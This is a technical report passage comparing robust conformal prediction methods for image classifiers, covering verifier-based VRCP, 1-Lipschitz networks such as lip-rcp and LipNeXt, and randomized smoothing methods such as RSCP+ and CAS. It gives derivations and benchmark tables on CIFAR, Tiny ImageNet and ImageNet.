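With a global constant, VRCP-I and VRCP-C would give the same sets. With a verifier, the sets can differ because the bounds vary from image to image and the two versions use opposite ends of the output range. VRCP-I bounds how far each label's probability can rise around the test image, while VRCP-C bounds how far the true label's probability can fall around the calibration images. In the two-neuron network at x = 2, the output can rise by 1 and fall by 5.

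VRCP-C also combines all its bounds into a single threshold, q⁺. If many calibration images lie in steep regions, q⁺ is high, and test images in flat regions get larger sets too. VRCP-I can keep the sets small for those images.

The choice between VRCP-C and VRCP-I also affects computing time. α-CROWN took about 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image on Jeary and colleagues' hardware. At that speed, bounding 4,500 calibration images would take nine hours, but VRCP-C does this only once and then adds almost no delay to a prediction. VRCP-I would add the same 7.2 seconds to every prediction, but its user can choose a different perturbation budget ε for each input, whereas VRCP-C needs a new calibration whenever ε changes.

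### Results for image classifiers

Jeary and colleagues trained small convolutional networks without any robust training because they assumed that the defender does not know ε in advance. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional and two dense layers and a test accuracy of 76.5%. The CIFAR-100 network has one more convolutional layer and a test accuracy of 55.7%. The Tiny ImageNet network has four convolutional and two dense layers and a test accuracy of 29.7%. They used α-CROWN for the two CIFAR networks and the faster CROWN for the Tiny ImageNet network. They targeted 90% coverage, used 50 random splits with 4,500 calibration and 5,000 test images, and attacked every test image with PGD. Each cell gives the average number of labels in a set, followed by the coverage under attack.

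| Data set and budget | Ordinary sets | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.03 | 1.72 (87.8%) | 4.45 (98.6%) | 5.02 (99.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, ε = 0.02 | 6.70 (89.0%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 23.7 (98.3%) |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 labels), ℓ2, ε = 0.02 | 38.2 (88.6%) | 72.5 (95.8%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.001 | 1.74 (87.2%) | 2.26 (94.7%) | 2.34 (93.1%) |

Both versions kept coverage above 90%, and VRCP-I gave the smaller sets in every row. Both also did much better than the noise-based method of Yan and colleagues. The basic form of that method returned every label on all three data sets at the ℓ2 budgets, and its improved form averaged 8.4, 26.4 and 90.6 labels per set.

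But the budgets are very small. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the 0.125 that Gendler and colleagues used, and PGD lowered the coverage of the ordinary sets by only two percentage points. To guarantee coverage against every possible attack within these budgets, VRCP-I returned two and a half times as many labels on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on CIFAR-100.

The two CIFAR-10 rows suggest that loose bounds cause much of this growth. The ℓ∞ attack reduced ordinary coverage slightly more than the ℓ2 attack did, yet the robust sets for the ℓ∞ budget are only half as large. PGD may miss the worst ℓ2 perturbation, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the difference in set size probably comes from how the verifier treats early layers. An attacker can concentrate an entire ℓ2 budget of 0.03 on one small patch of the image. When the verifier computes the limits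 l and u, it has to allow for this at every patch at once, although the attacker can do it at only one. For a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, the resulting range is at least 5.8 times as wide as under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001. Wider ranges make more neurons unstable and move the bounding lines further from the true outputs.

VRCP can in principle use any norm that the verifier supports. Jeary and colleagues claim that it handles ℓ1 budgets, but they test only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

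### Intervals instead of labels

The same approach works for regression, where the answer is a number y and the prediction set is an interval. Jeary and colleagues train a model to predict a low and a high quantile of y. The score is the larger of low(x) − y and y − high(x), which is positive if y falls outside the predicted interval and negative inside it. Ordinary conformal prediction extends the interval by q at both ends:

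[low(x) − q, high(x) + q].

VRCP-I replaces low(x) with its smallest value over the ball and high(x) with its largest. VRCP-C keeps the original formula but calibrates q on worst-case scores, computed from the verifier's upper bound on low(x) and lower bound on high(x).

The test data came from three simulated games in which several agents move around a plane. A three-layer network predicted the range of the total reward over five steps from the agents' starting positions. There were 2,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples. The bounds came from CROWN, and a one-step gradient attack perturbed the inputs within an ℓ∞ budget. Each cell in the table gives the average interval length and the coverage at the largest budget, ε = 0.04, again with a 90% target.

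| Game | Ordinary intervals | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.490 (74.5%) | 0.855 (98.5%) | 0.806 (96.6%) |
| Spread | 0.612 (76.8%) | 0.992 (99.1%) | 1.054 (97.7%) |
| Push | 0.652 (84.1%) | 0.800 (96.1%) | 0.795 (92.4%) |

Here the attack clearly reduced coverage, and the robust intervals restored it by growing between 22% and 74%. That makes these small networks a better case for verification than the image classifiers. The ranking of the two versions also changed. VRCP-C gave the shorter intervals in eight of the nine combinations of game and budget (three games, with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), so neither version is always preferable.

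### What happens in larger networks

An unstable neuron introduces an error of up to u|l|/(u − l), the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0. With l = −1 and u = 1 the gap is 0.5, and doubling the range doubles the gap. In a wide layer, errors from many neurons add up, because the verifier uses the worst line for each neuron even if no single input produces all these worst cases at once. In a deep network, the errors of one layer also widen the input ranges of the next, which makes more neurons unstable there. A local bound can therefore lose its advantage in a much larger network or at an only slightly larger budget.

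Training can counteract this. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods for training provably robust networks rely on interval bounds. Jeary and colleagues expect that adversarial training would tighten their bounds too, but this is not an option for a defender whose network is already trained.

For large networks, Jeary and colleagues expect complete verifiers to be too slow and incomplete ones too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues compared VRCP with their own Lipschitz-based method in 2025 and could not run VRCP on ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet network still appears to be the largest for which anyone has published verification-based conformal sets. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes exact verification as mostly limited to smaller models with known architectures.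 Its ImageNet comparison does list one result under verification, a 2023 network that provably keeps its correct top label on 35% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. That network needs only one forward pass per image because its designers controlled its Lipschitz constant during training instead of computing bounds around each input afterwards.

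## Do networks built with a known Lipschitz constant give usable prediction sets?

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product rule guarantees L_n ≤ 1 whatever the network's depth or weights, which removes the need to bound L_n after training. With such 1-Lipschitz networks, Massena and colleagues obtained robust prediction sets that averaged fewer than two labels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their sets averaged 111 labels even at a very small perturbation budget.

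### Why dividing by the norm is not enough

The simplest way to make a layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix by its largest singular value. The bound is valid, but it can be as loose as the norm product of the original network. In network B from earlier, W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10). Dividing each by its largest singular value, 10, gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The bound falls from 100 to 1, but the true constant falls from 1 to 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large.

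Orthogonal matrices solve this problem. An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix W with WᵀW = I. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. If the activation functions also preserve lengths, the whole network's matrix of slopes at any input is orthogonal, because it is a product of orthogonal matrices. Every small change to the input then changes the output by the same length. The norm product is loose when layers stretch different directions by different amounts. No layer does that here, so the bound of 1 is exact around every input and a local bound could not improve on it.

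Classifiers also need layers with fewer outputs than inputs, because an image contains far more numbers than there are labels. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is still 1 if the rows of W are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. Such a layer ignores some input directions, but this does not loosen the bound on a logit. The gradient of a logit comes from multiplying backwards through the network by the transposed matrices, and Wᵀ preserves length when WWᵀ = I. (A layer with more outputs than inputs can shorten the gradient.)

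### How to build the layers

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which destroys orthogonality. Most designs therefore train an unconstrained matrix θ and use a fixed formula to compute the orthogonal weights W from it. After training, the designer can usually compute W once and store it, so predictions take no longer than in an ordinary network.

The Cayley transform starts from B = θ − θᵀ, a matrix that changes sign when transposed, and computes

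W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹.

For a two-by-two θ, the entries of B are b, −b and two zeros. W then rotates the plane by an angle of 2·arctan(b/2), which is 90 degrees when b = 2. Training can therefore reach every rotation except a half turn. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

The Björck iteration starts from a matrix whose singular values lie between 0 and 1 and repeats

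W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The result never exceeds 1, so the bound still holds after stopping early, though it is slightly loose. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula is a gradient step on a penalty for non-orthogonal weights. Some early designs only added this penalty to the training objective, which made the weights nearly orthogonal but did not guarantee a bound.

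Convolutions are harder because the matrix of the whole layer has to be orthogonal, not just the small filter. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a filter on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. All such a filter can do is shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. A more useful orthogonal convolution has to mix several channels, and designers have found several ways to build one:

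- The Cayley transform works in frequency space, where a convolution with wrap-around edges becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency. The method makes each of these matrices orthogonal. Every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even at test time.
- Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) computes the exponential of a convolution as a truncated series. It has to do this for each input, so the designer cannot store the final weights.
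- Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) combines small orthogonal pieces into one filter, which the designer can store.

The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards negative values. If both weight matrices of network A, which computes |x|, are scaled to norm 1, the hidden neurons receive x/√2 and −x/√2, and the output is |x|/2. The bound of 1 is then twice the true constant. GroupSort sorts the values within each group, so it preserves the vector's norm. With groups of two, it turns x/√2 and −x/√2 into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. An output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then gives |x|, whose constant equals the bound of 1.

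Brau and colleagues describe a proof that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with one output, although the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm rather than ℓ2. ReLU networks can do the same if they have suitable residual connections. The simplest such layer has a single neuron with weights w and bias b and computes

x − 2w · ReLU(wᵀx + b) / ‖w‖².

The layer leaves x unchanged if the neuron is inactive and reflects x in the plane where wᵀx + b = 0 if it is active. Both operations preserve distances.

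### What the constraint costs

In principle, a 1-Lipschitz network can be as accurate as any other, because dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its top label. But the logits may then be so close together that a correction of L_n · ε is larger than the gaps between them. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 put its top logit 10.2 ahead of the next. A change to the image of about 0.07 in the ℓ2 norm was enough to remove this lead. For the same image, the top label of a 1-Lipschitz network was guaranteed to stay the same for changes of up to about 0.24.

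To get such guarantees, designers train the network to keep the logits far apart relative to the distances between images, which reduces accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network for ImageNet, with two billion parameters, had an accuracy of 57.0% when Hu and colleagues tuned it for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 41.0% when they tuned it for a budget of 1.

The table gives some of Hu and colleagues' results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the top label is correct and provably cannot change within the budget.

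| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
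| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest CIFAR-10 network in the table is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet that Gendler and colleagues attacked, but it was also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. On ImageNet, the best 1-Lipschitz network is almost 19 points less accurate than theirs.

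Lower accuracy makes conformal sets larger even before any correction for perturbations. If a classifier's top label is correct for 57% of images, a 90% coverage target requires the sets to contain the true label for at least another 33%. The sets for those images must also include at least one wrong label.

The extra training time depends on the method. In a small test network with two convolutional layers, Massena and colleagues measured an overhead of 20% with batches of 1,024 images and 10% with batches of 2,048. The overhead shrinks with larger batches because orthogonalising the weights takes the same time whatever the batch size. The overhead for their Tiny ImageNet network was 9.6%. Methods based on Fourier transforms are slower. On the same hardware, one pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, and 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with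 a billion parameters.

### How lip-rcp uses the network

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Massena and colleagues use a residual convolutional network with four stages, whose width grows from 64 to 512 channels. The ImageNet network also has four stages, growing from 256 to 2,048 channels, with three residual blocks per stage and GroupSort on pairs of neurons. Each of its residual blocks combines its input and output with learned weights that keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below.

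This kind of mixing can make the bound loose again. Suppose a block averages its input with a copy rotated by 90 degrees. The copy is as long as the input, but their average is only 0.71 times as long. A network that is 1-Lipschitz by design may therefore have a true constant below 1.

The training loss rewards large gaps between logits. For the two CIFAR data sets, Massena and colleagues set the desired margin to 0.6. At ε = 0.03 no logit can change by more than 0.03, which is small compared with this margin.

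After training, lip-rcp uses the sigmoid score and the correction described earlier, with L_n = 1. The correction takes constant time at calibration and test, whereas CAS, which averages scores over noisy copies of the image, runs the network on every copy.

### Results on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet

Massena and colleagues followed the benchmark of Jeary and colleagues, which used ℓ2 budgets of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They set a 90% coverage target and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the held-out images into calibration and test sets. On all three data sets, lip-rcp gave smaller sets than VRCP and the noise-based methods, with coverage closer to the target.

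However, this comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the network. VRCP ran on small networks that a verifier could handle, CAS ran on ResNet-50 networks, and lip-rcp ran on networks trained for robustness. Massena and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a single 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters. The table combines those results, averaged over ten runs, with others for the same data set and budget.

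| Method | Network | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRCP-I | small convolutional network | 4.45 | 98.6% |
| lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | 1.72 | 94.9% |
| lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | 1.89 | 92.8% |
| CAS, 1,024 noise samples | same 10.7-million network | 2.30 | 94.6% |
| VRCP with CROWN | same 10.7-million network | out of memory | – |

On the shared network, the lip-rcp sets were 18% smaller than the CAS sets. This advantage is modest and might shrink if the noise level of CAS were tuned, since Massena and colleagues set it by a rule of thumb. The difference in speed was much larger, with lip-rcp taking 10 seconds per run and CAS taking 2,615.

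Sets that average 1.72 or 1.89 labels out of ten are small enough to be useful. The unprotected sets of Jeary and colleagues' small network were about as large, averaging 1.72 labels, but those of an ordinary ResNet-50 in Massena and colleagues' experiments averaged only 1.09. A user who switches from that ResNet-50 to a 1-Lipschitz network gets larger sets because of the correction and any loss of accuracy.

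These two effects are hard to separate because Massena and colleagues report clean accuracy for only one CIFAR-10 network, which reached 72.6% in a separate experiment in the appendix. That network's ordinary prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels, more than the robust sets of the two 1-Lipschitz networks in the table. Those two networks must therefore separate the labels better, and 72.6% probably understates their accuracy.

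The experiment with the 72.6% network tested a different attack, in which someone alters calibration images to lower the threshold. A 1-Lipschitz network limits how far each altered image can move its own score, and altering k images can shift the threshold by at most about k ranks. The defender can therefore compute the worst case and raise the threshold to compensate. With 4,750 calibration images, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 per altered image and k = 50, the average set grew only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. Coverage on clean test images rose to 90.9%, as expected, because 50 images are about 1% of the calibration set.

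### The ImageNet result

On ImageNet, Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS at an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 and a 90% target.

| Method | Images | Average set size | Coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 50,000 | 111.0 | 97.4% | 0.012 s |
| lip-rcp | 500 | 118.5 | 97.5% | – |
| CAS | 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s |

Both methods used 40% of the images for calibration. CAS returned every label for every image, so its guarantee had no practical value. The small number of images does not explain CAS's result, because lip-rcp's results were almost the same with 500 images as with 50,000.

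The number of noise samples is a more likely explanation. CAS has to correct for the error of averaging over a finite sample, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that this correction makes CAS's sets much larger below about 2,000 samples. Massena and colleagues used 1,024. They did not test BinCP, a noise-based method introduced in the binary certificate paper, which needs only about 150 samples on CIFAR-10 and improves on CAS even more on ImageNet. Their comparison therefore shows only that lip-rcp beats one smoothing method that needs many samples, when that method is run with few.

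The networks also differed. CAS ran on a ResNet-50 trained without added noise, although smoothing usually works better on networks trained on noisy images. Noise training alone may not have been enough, however. When Massena and colleagues ran CAS with 64 samples on a ResNet-110 trained with noise, it still returned all ten labels for every CIFAR-10 test image.

A set of 111 labels is too large to identify what is in the picture, but it excludes the other 889 labels with a proven error rate, which might help a system that only needs to rule out certain labels. Set sizes could also vary widely around this average, with short lists for easy images and several hundred labels for hard ones.

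The coverage of 97.4% helps explain the size of the sets. With a global Lipschitz constant, the correction only raises the threshold, so the robust sets are identical to the ordinary sets the same network would produce at a higher coverage target. If Massena and colleagues measured coverage on clean images, which they do not state, their robust 90% sets are the network's ordinary 97.4% sets. With 1,000 possible labels, raising coverage from 90% to 97.4% means covering more of the difficult images, which can require adding many labels to every set.

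Even an exact bound would give excess coverage on clean images, because the sets leave room for an attack that did not happen, so the 7.4 points of excess coverage don't measure how loose the bound is. If an attacker could raise every true label's score by the full correction, coverage would fall back to about 90%. Measuring the looseness would require attacking the network as strongly as possible and checking how far coverage stays above the target. A weak attack would also leave coverage high, so only a drop to nearly 90% would be conclusive.

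### How small the budgets are

When pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 brightness levels, an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 lets an attacker change at most 26 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image by one level each. The budget of 0.25 that Gendler and colleagues used on ImageNet allows about 4,000 such changes.

The actual protection could be weaker still, because Massena and colleagues do not state how they scaled the ImageNet pixels. Many systems divide pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.225, before passing them to the network. If the budget of 0.02 applies after this division, it equals 0.0045 on the original scale, and the attacker could change only a single colour value by one level. (These counts are this report's own calculation.) They also give no clean accuracy for the ImageNet network, so we cannot tell how many of the 111 labels are due to a weak classifier and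 how many to the correction.

Massena and colleagues list larger budgets as future work. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.25 would make the correction 12.5 times larger, and the sets already average 111 labels at 0.02. A network trained for larger margins might keep the sets smaller, but it would be less accurate.

They also state that their guarantee covers only ℓ2 perturbations. It extends to ℓ1 budgets of the same size, because the ℓ2 norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, but the sets may be larger than necessary. For ℓ∞ budgets, the conversion depends on the size of the image. A budget of 0.001 per colour value requires an ℓ2 budget of 0.055 on CIFAR-10, which is less than twice the 0.03 they tested. On ImageNet it requires 0.39, which is 19 times the budget they tested there.

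lip-rcp needs a network designed to have a tight Lipschitz bound, because the bounds available for ordinary trained networks are usually too loose. This rules out most vision transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified guarantees at perturbation budgets comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Larger 1-Lipschitz networks

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz networks had at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt scales further because its training updates never leave the set of orthogonal matrices. Instead of adding a matrix to W, each update computes

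W ← W · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

and A is a small matrix that changes sign when transposed. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too. For small updates, Hu and colleagues keep only the terms up to A², A³ or A⁴, which makes the update cheap but leaves a small error. Once per pass through the data, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

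LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels at every pixel, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, and rotates the channels back. The shift wraps around at the edges, so it only rearranges values and preserves lengths exactly. The block then rotates the channels again and takes the absolute value of some of them, which serves the same purpose as GroupSort.

On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers brought almost no further improvement. On smaller data sets, larger networks began to lose certified accuracy unless Hu and colleagues added generated training images.

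The proofs behind these networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format to save time. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the product would be 1.37, and a correction based on L_n = 1 would be too small. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which such details mattered. Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, another method for training networks with Lipschitz guarantees. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on many of them. A defender who relies on a 1-Lipschitz design should therefore compute a guaranteed upper bound on the norms of the final stored weights.

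No published study appears to have built conformal prediction sets from LipNeXt or any other 1-Lipschitz network with a billion parameters, though this would require only a calibration set and one forward pass per image. The certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 0.14 is encouraging, since that budget is seven times the one Massena and colleagues used on ImageNet. But certified accuracy only counts images whose top label is correct. The size of the prediction sets also depends on the 43% of images whose top label is wrong, and on how many wrong labels have logits just below the cut-off.

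## Can added noise give any network a known Lipschitz constant?

Randomized smoothing averages a network's score over random noise added to the input. The averaged score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, whatever the network's depth or weights. Gendler and colleagues built the first robust conformal method on it, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). The defender no longer needs to bound L_n, but the network has to classify very noisy images, and estimating the average takes many passes through the network for each image. Later methods have reduced the number of passes from thousands to one.

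### Why averaging limits the slope

Start with a score s(x, y) between 0 and 1, such as one minus the softmax output. Let v be noise that adds an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each of the d input numbers. The smoothed score is the average

m(x) = E[s(x + v, y)].

RSCP then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(m(x)) follows in three steps.

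1. Move the input in some direction u of length 1. The slope of m in that direction is E[s(x + v, y) · Z]/σ, where Z is the noise along u, measured in standard deviations. This comes from differentiating the normal density, so the network itself need not have a gradient.
2. Z is a standard normal variable. Among all scores between 0 and 1 with average m, E[s · Z] is largest when the score is 1 for the highest values of Z and 0 for the rest. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(m)), where φ is the height of the bell curve.
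3. The slope of m is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(m))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at m is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(m)). The chain rule multiplies the two, and 1/σ remains.

A score that is 0 on one side of a plane and 1 on the other reaches this slope exactly, so proving a smaller constant requires knowing more about the network.

Gendler and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125 for CIFAR-10, which gives a constant of 1/σ = 4 and a correction of ε/σ = 0.5. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.70 for the smoothed score, the robust set includes labels with smoothed scores up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.70) + 0.5) = Φ(1.02), or about 0.85. The constant would also be 4 for AlexNet, whose norm product is 36 million.

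Applying Φ⁻¹ makes the correction smaller where the average is close to 0 or 1. The plain average m has a Lipschitz constant of 0.4/σ, so using it directly would mean adding 0.2 to every threshold. A threshold of 0.95 would then exceed 1, and the prediction set would include every label, whereas RSCP raises that threshold only to 0.984.

The same result gives a conservative score. An attack within the budget cannot push a smoothed score of m below

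h(m) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ).

For example, h(0.5) = 0.31 when ε/σ = 0.5. The later methods in this section all apply h, but to different quantities.

### What the noise costs

The constant 1/σ does not depend on the number of inputs d, but the noise gets longer as d grows, with a typical length of σ√d. For a CIFAR image (d = 3,072) and σ = 0.25, that length is about 13.9, or 111 times the budget of 0.125. The noise changes each colour value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and σ = 0.5, the typical length is 194.

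Noise this long can hide an attack because it spreads over all d directions, while the attack moves the image in only one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in that direction, so the attack shifts the distribution of noisy images by half a standard deviation. The distributions around the clean and attacked images therefore overlap by about 80%, whatever the value of d.

The network still has to recognise the noisy images. Gendler and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on clean images often gives sets too large to be informative, so they trained theirs on images with the same noise they used for smoothing. Training on noisy images made the classifier less accurate and enlarged even the uncorrected sets. A larger σ therefore reduces the correction but worsens the scores. On CIFAR-100, σ = 2ε gave the smallest sets.

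A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to clean each noisy image before a vision transformer classifies it. Because the noise is added before the denoiser, the proof treats the two models as one network and the constant stays 1/σ. The bound therefore also covers ordinary trained transformers, for which layer-by-layer bounds are useless.

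Smoothing makes the scores harder to attack even without the correction. Gendler and colleagues tested uncorrected sets built from smoothed scores against an attack designed for smoothed models, and coverage was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet. When the scores were not smoothed, coverage under attack fell to between 27% and 38%. With RSCP's correction as well as smoothing, coverage was slightly above the 90% target.

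The independence from dimension holds only for ℓ2 budgets and smaller regions such as ℓ1 balls of the same radius. For the earlier photograph, an ℓ2 budget has to be 6.1 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With σ = 2ε, the noise on each colour value would have a standard deviation of about 12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the image unrecognisable.

### The average is only an estimate

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so RSCP estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, 256 for the CIFAR data sets and 64 for ImageNet. Gendler and colleagues saw almost no change in coverage or set size beyond 256 copies, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work.

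Without that bound, RSCP as implemented had no proven guarantee. The constant 1/σ applies to the exact average, but the program compares estimates of it. If the scores of the copies are all 0 or 1 with an average of 0.70, an estimate from 256 copies has a standard error of 0.03, so the estimate for an attacked image can exceed that for the clean one by more than the correction allows.

Yan and colleagues close this gap with RSCP+, which uses the estimate itself as the nonconformity score. The noise is drawn independently for each image, which makes the estimates for clean images exchangeable, so ordinary calibration works. The only remaining task is to relate the estimate for the attacked test image to the estimate for its clean version.

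Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, does this. With N copies, each estimate lies within

b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

of the true average on the side that matters, except with probability β. RSCP+ goes from the clean estimate to the clean average, from there to the attacked average, and from there to the attacked estimate. It therefore needs the margin b twice, and a label enters if its estimate is at most

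Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b.

RSCP+ calibrates q for coverage 1 − α + 2β to allow for the two possible failures. Yan and colleagues use β = 0.001, which raises the calibration target from 90% to 90.2%.

That increase is negligible, but the margins are large enough to matter. The table gives the corrected threshold for q = 0.70 and ε/σ = 0.5 (author's calculation). Its last column shows the set sizes that Yan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 using the transformed score described below.

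| Copies N | Margin b | Corrected threshold for q = 0.70 | Average set size, transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 1.04 (every label enters) | 2.294 |
| 512 | 0.082 | 0.98 | 2.094 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.94 | 1.954 |
| 2,048 | 0.041 | 0.92 | 1.867 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.90 | 1.816 |
| exact average | 0 | 0.85 | – |

With 256 copies, every label enters the prediction set once q exceeds about 0.64. RSCP+ with the original scores returned every label on CIFAR-10 (10 labels), CIFAR-100 (100) and ImageNet (1,000). Because b is proportional to 1/√N, halving it takes four times as many copies.

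### What a better score recovers

Yan and colleagues avoid the full sets by changing the score before smoothing. They replace each score with its rank among the true-label scores of 500 held-out examples, so a rank of 0.9 means the score is higher than 90% of them. They then apply a steep sigmoid centred at 0.9 with temperature 1/400, which maps a rank of 0.89 to 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 to 0.98.

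The new score is therefore usually close to 1 when a noisy copy scores above the usual 90% threshold and close to 0 when it doesn't, so its average is roughly the share of copies above the threshold. For an easy image, the new score is close to 0 for the true label and close to 1 for the wrong labels on nearly every copy. The margins therefore matter less than with softmax scores, many of which aren't close to 0 or 1.

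At ε = 0.125, this transformation reduced the average set from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.1 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at ε = 0.25, the sets still contained all 1,000 labels. When Yan and colleagues also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, the average set fell to 59.1 labels. Hoeffding's margin allows for the largest variation possible between 0 and 1, while Bernstein's uses the variation observed among the copies, which is small when nearly all of them agree.

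The other proposal is to train the network for the task. Each training step splits a batch of images into a calibration part and a test part, builds smoothed and corrected prediction sets, and penalises sets that are large or omit the correct label. It replaces hard cut-offs with smooth ones so that gradients exist. This training reduced the CIFAR-100 sets further, from 26.1 to 18.3 labels, but did not help on CIFAR-10. The transformation, which needs no training, gave most of the improvement.

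### Using the whole distribution of scores

Averaging discards information that could limit the attacker. Suppose every noisy copy of an image gives a label a score of exactly 0.5. Normal noise can reach any point, so the score must be 0.5 almost everywhere, and an attacker cannot change the average. But RSCP uses only the average, so it has to allow for a drop to h(0.5) = 0.31.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use the full distribution of the noisy scores instead. Their method is called CAS, for CDF-aware sets, after the cumulative distribution function. For a score between 0 and 1, the average equals the area under the curve P(s > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities is itself the average of a yes-or-no score, so it can fall no further than h allows. In terms of nonconformity scores, the new lower bound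 is

∫₀¹ h(P(s > t)) dt.

In the example, P(s > t) is 1 for t below 0.5 and 0 above. Since h(1) = 1 and h(0) = 0, the bound is 0.5, which is the exact value. If half the copies score 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.46. It falls to RSCP's 0.31 only if half the copies score 0 and the other half 1.

The new bound is never looser, because h is convex. Its slope at p is e^(zε/σ − ε²/(2σ²)), where z = Φ⁻¹(p), and this rises with p. The average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. A program has to divide the range of scores into a finite number of bins, which loses a little of this advantage.

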